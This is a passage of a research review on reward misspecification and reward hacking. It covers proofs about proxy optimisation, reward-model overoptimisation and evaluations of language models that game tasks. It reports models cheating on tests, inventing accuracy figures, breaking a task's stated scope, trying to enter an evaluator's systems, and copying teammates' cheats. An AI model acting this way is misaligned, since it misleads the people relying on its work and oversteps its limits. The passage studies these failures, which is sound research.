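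For example, suppose there are a million ordinary policies and one rogue policy. Half of the ordinary policies have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.6, and the other half have a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.4. The rogue policy has a proxy reward of 20 and a true value of 0. Choosing at random gives an expected true value of 0.5. At λ = 0.5 this rises to 0.516, because the agent favours the better ordinary policies. At λ = 0.6 it drops to 0.474, and at λ = 1 it is 0.002, because the agent now chooses the rogue policy more than 99 percent of the time.

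The theorem shows that a useful range of λ exists for a suitable proxy, which the proof constructs by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. It doesn't establish where the range ends or whether the gain is worth having. In the example, the gain is about 3 percent, and increasing the pressure by a fifth turns it into a loss.

### What the proof assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. Real preferences violate this assumption, because anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them.

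*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges this limitation and offers a second theorem for an extreme kind of generalisation. The theorem divides outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The formula is the same but uses the attainability of groups. The paper argues that the bound may be just as large as before. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than any outcome in it.

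This reply depends heavily on the outcomes in a group being attainable together. If each group instead contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could reach at least one outcome in a given group 63 percent of the time. The bound would then fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. A group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" contains a great many different histories, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in most environments. The paper leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

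The theorem also assumes that what an agent could bring about is independent of what people want. This excludes some very simple safe objectives. If the grid's logs record whether the agent changed anything, the designers could reward only histories in which it changed nothing. That rule fits in one sentence and keeps the contemporary value. It also makes the agent useless, so the difficulty returns once the designers want it to do something new. But the example shows that the size of the bound comes partly from the theorem's assumptions, not just from the complexity of human preferences.

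The designers in the model also fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The paper suggests instead letting the agent keep learning what people want by using their feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or observing the environment. This is similar to the periodic revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, and it needs an agent that doesn't obstruct revisions to its objective.

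Finally, the agent in the proofs maximises its proxy perfectly. In practice, developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. The paper concedes that such a model does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Training also leaves the errors that Maier and colleagues list, so no real system maximises its proxy perfectly. A system that is far from perfect could still be capable enough to cause a disaster, but Theorem 1 does not prove that it would.

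*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of jobs with several tasks. It treats the AI system as a worker whose evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the real goal, and argues that reward hacking gets worse without limit as systems become more agentic. It too describes what an optimising agent would do in equilibrium, so it doesn't settle how closely real systems behave like one.

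### Rare errors with enormous scores

Developers already limit optimisation when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method used on the language model with the flipped sign, the reward comes from a model of human ratings. This reward model is more reliable on familiar kinds of text, so developers subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model's responses and the original model's.

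Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In that case, the original model occasionally produces responses with enormous proxy rewards, and a new model can produce them slightly more often while incurring almost no penalty.

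For example, suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is either 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail). A new model gets a reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the original. Its responses with rewards above t contribute at least 10 to its average reward in every row of the table.

| Reward exceeded, t | How often the new model exceeds it | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
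| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10.0 | 0.00003 |

With the light tail, the extra reward always requires about 10 units of divergence (here in natural logarithms). With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero. In the last row, 999,999 in a million of the new model's responses are just like the original's, and the extra reward comes from the one remaining response. If true utility has a light tail, the new model is hardly more useful than the original, despite its much higher score. Kwa and colleagues call training "catastrophic" if it achieves nothing, even if it leaves nobody worse off, which is a milder sense of the word than Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use.

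They also prove that relaxing the penalty can make utility arbitrarily high if utility has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of utility.

To see which case applies, they tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for samples of up to 30,000 texts were mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would score highly. If a language model used the best text they found 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These results are some evidence against the heavy-tailed case, but they come from small models, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

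Independence is the more doubtful condition. Suppose a reward model judges excellent and terrible responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but the highest scores go to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so stronger selection keeps picking middling responses. Experiments have found that true performance falls under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models measured by Kwa and colleagues look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and utility may explain this.

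The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence will more likely grow together under the usual penalty. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed target. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new misspecification. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the program has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

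Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that have become much more likely than they were. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 16.1 and then 20.7, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that excludes power laws like the one in the example. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. Limiting the proxy reward prevents absurd scores, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the remaining optimisation does any good.

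### Deciding where to stop

Maier and colleagues use this kind of mathematics to argue more broadly that nobody can predict when further optimisation becomes harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system and measure how far the proxy departs from it. They add that the damage may be irreversible, because highly optimised agents will tend to acquire resources and resist correction, which helps with almost any goal. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the capacity of their models.

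The call for caution is reasonable if the damage would be irreversible, but the argument has gaps. Not knowing whether a system is in the harmful regime does not make that regime the default. Maier and colleagues call it only a "plausible default" and acknowledge that the underlying results hold for specific families of distributions. The theorems on proxies also do not establish the claim about resources and resistance, which is a further premise that some philosophers dispute.

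They also oversimplify the role of heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the measure stops being correlated with the goal among the top scorers, but the goal keeps improving, a case they call *benign*. If the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point demanded on the measure still brings about 0.8 points of the goal. In another example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this decline faster. Selecting ten times harder cuts the expected goal by a factor of about 100 with one heavy-tailed error, and by about 1,000 with another whose tail is lighter.

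The most practical objection is that nobody can know whether a given limit comes before the breaking point if that point can't be located in advance. Choosing a safe limit requires some information about how wrong the proxy might be.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to use such information. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the proxy and the true reward become two directions in the same space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually, though, the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible policies and has to follow it, and the path that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The same can happen each time the path turns again.

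If the designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop in time. The rule is to stop when:

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest possible rate. Until then, every true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy is still rising. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for optimisers whose gains per step shrink steadily, this is the best point to stop if the true reward is the least favourable one within that angle.

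They tested the rule on small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on the mix of environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The fall never occurred with the rule, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed to stop as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even if most would keep rising.

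If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection, and in the worst case the result is as bad as ordinary optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to train the reward or from expert judgements of the true reward. Experts who never hear about a harm will underestimate the angle, so training will continue past the point where it should have stopped.

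## Experiments with agents trained on misstated rewards

A rule for stopping optimisation in time, like the one Karwowski and colleagues propose, needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy is. In a laboratory, researchers can write down both the proxy and the true reward, train an agent on the proxy and score its behaviour on both. The agent never receives the true reward, so it does not register any fall in that reward as a harm. These experiments also test how agents behave when they are good at maximising a reward but far from perfect, a question the proofs leave open.

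### Accidental discoveries

OpenAI originally included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark, not a study of misspecification. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. However, the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent's boat circled a lagoon, where it never ran out of targets because they reappear after a while.

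Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, this means:

bonus for a step = potential of the new position − potential of the old position

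If the potential were how far along the course the boat was, a full circle in the lagoon would earn nothing, because the boat would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. In CoastRunners, the boat keeps the points it earns from hitting targets even when it circles back.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of agents exploiting misstated rewards. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

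Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, flawed rewards and loopholes in the environment. Both occurred in a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield points. Some enemies regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and attacked again instead of killing them. In experiments without this extra reward for damage, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their own units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well enough to raise their reward. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues would have attributed the same behaviour to flawed rewards if the designers had instead penalised agents for leaving.

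Collections like these show that capable optimisers find such loopholes, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues selected 26 anecdotes for being surprising, and *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list, limits the list to clear hacks. Nobody catalogues the training runs in which a rough proxy worked well enough. A competition is slightly better evidence of frequency, because many teams face the same proxy. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and made no progress towards the game's goal. Almost all the known cases also had trivial effects, such as the burning boat, which OpenAI called "harmless and amusing".

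### Nine proxies for four tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied one thing at a time in four simulated environments to find out when reward hacking happens. In the first two, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, or tightens and relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the other two, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes or flies a plane in the Atari game River Raid.

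Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified proxies for these tasks and divided them into three types, which they explain with a traffic example. In it, a city aims to keep commutes short and limit acceleration, which raises carbon emissions.

- A proxy with the wrong *weights* measures both but counts acceleration too little, so emissions rise.
- A proxy with the wrong *concept* (Pan and colleagues call this "ontological") replaces commuting time with something that sounds equivalent, such as average speed.
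- A proxy with the wrong *scope* measures the right thing in too few places. If the city monitors speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, the system can push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows what happened as Pan and colleagues trained larger neural networks on each proxy.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
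| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
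| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| River Raid | Added penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did damage, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong concept. This fits the intuition that measuring the right things in the wrong proportions is safer than measuring the wrong thing, but nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern. Five of the nine proxies did damage overall, but that is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because the researchers wrote these proxies to study failure.

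The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The agents were trained to maximise average speed, but the true reward depended on commuting time. Small networks let the controlled car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks kept it stopped on the ramp.

A hypothetical example shows why keeping a car on the ramp can score well on average speed. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has three kilometres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in two minutes. If it stays put, the other twenty drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.6, even counting the stationary car as zero. But if the ramp car takes an hour to arrive, the average commute rises from 120 seconds to 267. The longer the car waits, the longer its commute becomes,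 but the extra waiting doesn't lower the average speed any further.

### More capable agents

In each comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the task and the proxy reward fixed and changed only the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The drop in true reward is therefore an effect of size, which anecdotes could not show.

Other experiments made agents more capable in different ways. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In River Raid, longer training on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight raised both rewards at first, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one. A larger network had done no harm with that kind of proxy, so a "no" in the table doesn't mean that a proxy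 is safe under every kind of optimisation pressure.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions* and warn that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller networks. In the traffic case, the drop was probably sudden because the car either merges or doesn't, so a network that learns to block the ramp changes its behaviour completely. Choices that vary by degree, such as how much insulin to give, leave more room for gradual decline, and the insulin case had no sudden shift.

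In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even in fully trained agents that were hacking the proxy, so checking for a correlation in advance would not have ruled out hacking. The exception was average speed on the merging road, where the correlation was negative.

The size of the harm depends on whose values count as the true reward. In the COVID case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many public health officials would call that policy a success, but the true reward fell because it included the political cost of restricting people who could not yet see an outbreak. In the insulin case, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost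 more overall, which harms a patient who cannot afford it. In *Correlated Proxies* and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), cost is instead the proxy and health is the true reward.

The reversed version produces much more obvious harm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compares agents trained on the proxy with a sensible starting policy, and reports the median true reward over five training runs. For insulin, the starting policy scored −72,600, an agent trained on the proxy scored −599,000, and one trained on the true reward scored −43,400. For traffic, the corresponding scores were −2,280, −57,380 and −930. In both tasks, the agent trained on the proxy did far worse than the starting policy, while the agent trained on the true reward did better. These results strongly confirm that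 the effect is real in these simulators, but they are weak evidence about other settings because Liu, Sun and Zheng chose environments in which they already expected reward hacking. The paper also tests a remedy for this kind of proxy.

### Detecting the change

If the true reward can fall without warning, an operator who cannot measure it needs another way to detect the fall. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compare an unknown agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, a smaller network whose behaviour people have checked. The more the actions differ, the more suspicious the unknown agent looks.

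The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A detector that averaged the differences over time (measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence) scored 88.9 percent on the traffic bottleneck test but 45.2 percent on the COVID test. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88.1 percent on COVID but 57.1 percent on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tests, so an operator would have to know which detector suited a failure before seeing it. The scores are also imprecise because the benchmark contains only 74 agents, and one of the researchers labelled them.

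*Correlated Proxies* suggests one reason why comparing actions can fail. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step looks almost normal at any moment, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A check on blood sugar would catch this easily, but only if someone had thought to include one.

### Gold and proxy reward models

For language models, collecting enough human ratings to trace the rise and fall of the true reward would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the result with the gold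 model.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model, and *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the selected response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n at 100, it was a response about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

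Averaged over many prompts, the results followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let R be the gain in gold score. Then:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (values chosen for illustration), the peak is at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the following results:

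| Responses compared, n | d | Gain in gold score, R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Past about 1,400 responses, sampling more makes the chosen response worse on average. The decline is slow, and even the best of a million responses is much better than a single one. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5, and falls back to zero at about 12.2. Training past that point would leave the model worse than the untrained one.

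Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy fails on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers did better may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

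One result seems to conflict with the experiments on traffic and insulin. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this may not hold generally. The experiments also differ because the networks in the study by Pan and colleagues learned their tasks from scratch, and a larger one could find strategies that a smaller one could not, whereas both language models were already competent before they were optimised against the proxy. How strongly a system is optimised against its proxy may matter more than its size.

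### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for DPO and related methods when the model moves far enough from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for an idealised model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve, that:

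gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the ceiling set by the data is 4.17, which a KL divergence of about 8.7 is enough to reach. Optimising beyond that cannot raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling to only 4.69.

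Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, and this formula accounted for at least 97 percent of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the main finding that returns from more data diminish quickly.

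This gives developers a rough idea of where to stop, which the general proofs could not. But the rule holds only if the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If the raters never see a harm, or don't recognise it, collecting more of their comparisons will not teach the proxy to avoid it. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

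Their riddle illustrates the problem. With n at 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. *Correlated Proxies* had the same problem with its own large reward model. In every other environment, the researchers trained agents on the true reward to set an upper limit on performance. They did not do this for the language model because, with enough optimisation, it could hack the "true" reward as well.

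## Tests and field reports of language models that game their tasks

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, most language models can explain that a user wants working code, not a program that merely fools the tests. Such a model can still cause unregistered harm if it recognises a cheat and carries on. If it drops the plan instead, it has registered the error.

### Telling a model not to cheat

In METR's tests, o3 disowned its plan ten times out of ten, but only when asked afterwards. METR also tried supplying the information in advance, by adding one of four instructions to a prompt that asked o3 to make a training script run faster. The evaluators ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

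| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 70 and 80 percent is only two runs, too few to rank the instructions in the table, but none of them came close to stopping the behaviour. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison is slightly unfair to o3, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

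The cheating rate also varied widely between tasks. On HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempts.

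More specific instructions work better. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. Five involve no programming. In one, a customer service chatbot has to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The measure of gaming is:

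gaming rate = share of hostile customers who get no link − share of friendly customers who get no link

with any negative result counted as zero. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one.

Telling a model not to use a specific exploit lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In a sales task where models could reach a quota by logging invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. The researchers knew which exploit to forbid, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people who deploy a model usually won't know this.

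### What training rewards

A model receives no reward during METR's tests, so METR treats the cheating as evidence of what it learned in training. A made-up example shows how training could teach a model to cheat even if it knows better. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability h. A cheat passes 90 percent of the time unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d and costs one point. Then:

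average reward for honest work = h

average reward for cheating = 0.9 × (1 − d) − d

If the monitor catches 20 percent of cheats, cheating earns 0.52, which is less than honest work earns on an easy task where h is 0.8 but more than it earns on a hard one where h is 0.4. A subtler cheat that the monitor catches only 2 percent of the time earns 0.86, more than honest work on either task. These formulas don't include the model's knowledge of what the user wants, just as the router's score doesn't include injuries. Developers can bring that knowledge in by also training on ratings of whether the model did what the user intended, but those ratings will miss some cheats too.

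Comparisons of related models provide the best evidence that training matters. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every task could be solved honestly. A grader outside the models' reach recomputed the answers, and a separate program searched the activity logs for shortcuts.

In one task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and found that it never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72 percent of the cheating episodes contained an explicit justification.

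R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, whereas it trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, since all the training after the initial stage differed between the two models. The gap also appeared in all four families of tasks, but those figures deserve less weight because V3's rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent cannot be simple counts from the sample. Each family had ten six-step instances, so a single cheat would come to more than 1 percent.

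Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in the same way. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. All of the models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, so the larger increase in programming fits the explanation that models learn to cheat where training has graded them most.

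Some of the increase is probably due to greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. The researchers also had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't tell how much gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. Still, the two studies found an effect in the same direction using different tasks and partly different models, so coincidence is unlikely.

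Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second increase is too small to be significant by itself, but the overall pattern is what we would expect from the made-up example when h falls. Closing the loopholes cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and left the success rate almost unchanged, so the cheating rate depends on the test environment as well as the model.

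OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested more directly whether a model follows its users or its grader. Rogero describes their July 2026 study, in which they fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then checked which preferences it followed when these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as its training progressed. The study comes close to directly answering whether a model can have information about what people prefer without treating actions against those preferences as errors, because the researchers supplied that information and o3 still followed the grader. However, the study covers only one model, which is now old.

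Models that learn to cheat in training may also misbehave elsewhere, so a grader that misses a cheat can lead to more harm than the cheat itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 study of reward-seeking found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Rogero reports a similar result from Anthropic in November 2025, when learning to cheat sharply increased deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

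### Whether models notice at the time

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some evidence on what models recognise before they cheat. In its tests, models search for a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer network. They are allowed to hack the target but must stay within a stated scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal.

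All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports how often each model did so in 475 runs: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could shift each figure by two or three points, so the three OpenAI models can't be reliably ranked, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. An AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as minimums.

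When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then either went ahead or stopped. This shows that a model's knowledge can work as an error signal, but doesn't always. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it can leave out what caused the behaviour, but a model that considers whether an action is cheating before taking it clearly has the concept of cheating available.

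One AISI test was impossible to complete because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying and eventually attempted to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The alert was a runtime check in the sense used earlier, and it detected the attempt even though the model's own reasoning had not prevented it.

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Rogero lists other studies with conflicting results. Two found more cheating in more capable models, though in each study one developer's models were an exception, and a third found less. Pan and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they enlarged the networks of their traffic and insulin agents, probably because they held the reward fixed, whereas a new language model usually comes with new training as well.

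### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams whose members read each other's work. Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on such teams in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, and was told not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

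Seven percent of agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. The rule against cheating was the same throughout, but the information about which work would pass changed.

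Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat the label as permission and that the record simply shows them how to cheat. Both seem to play a part. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so the label matters. But copying remained common even when the record showed that the cheat had failed an audit. An unlabelled snippet with a working cheat also raised cheating among agents working alone, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

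Vaid also searched the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a pattern associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, the activity scored 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

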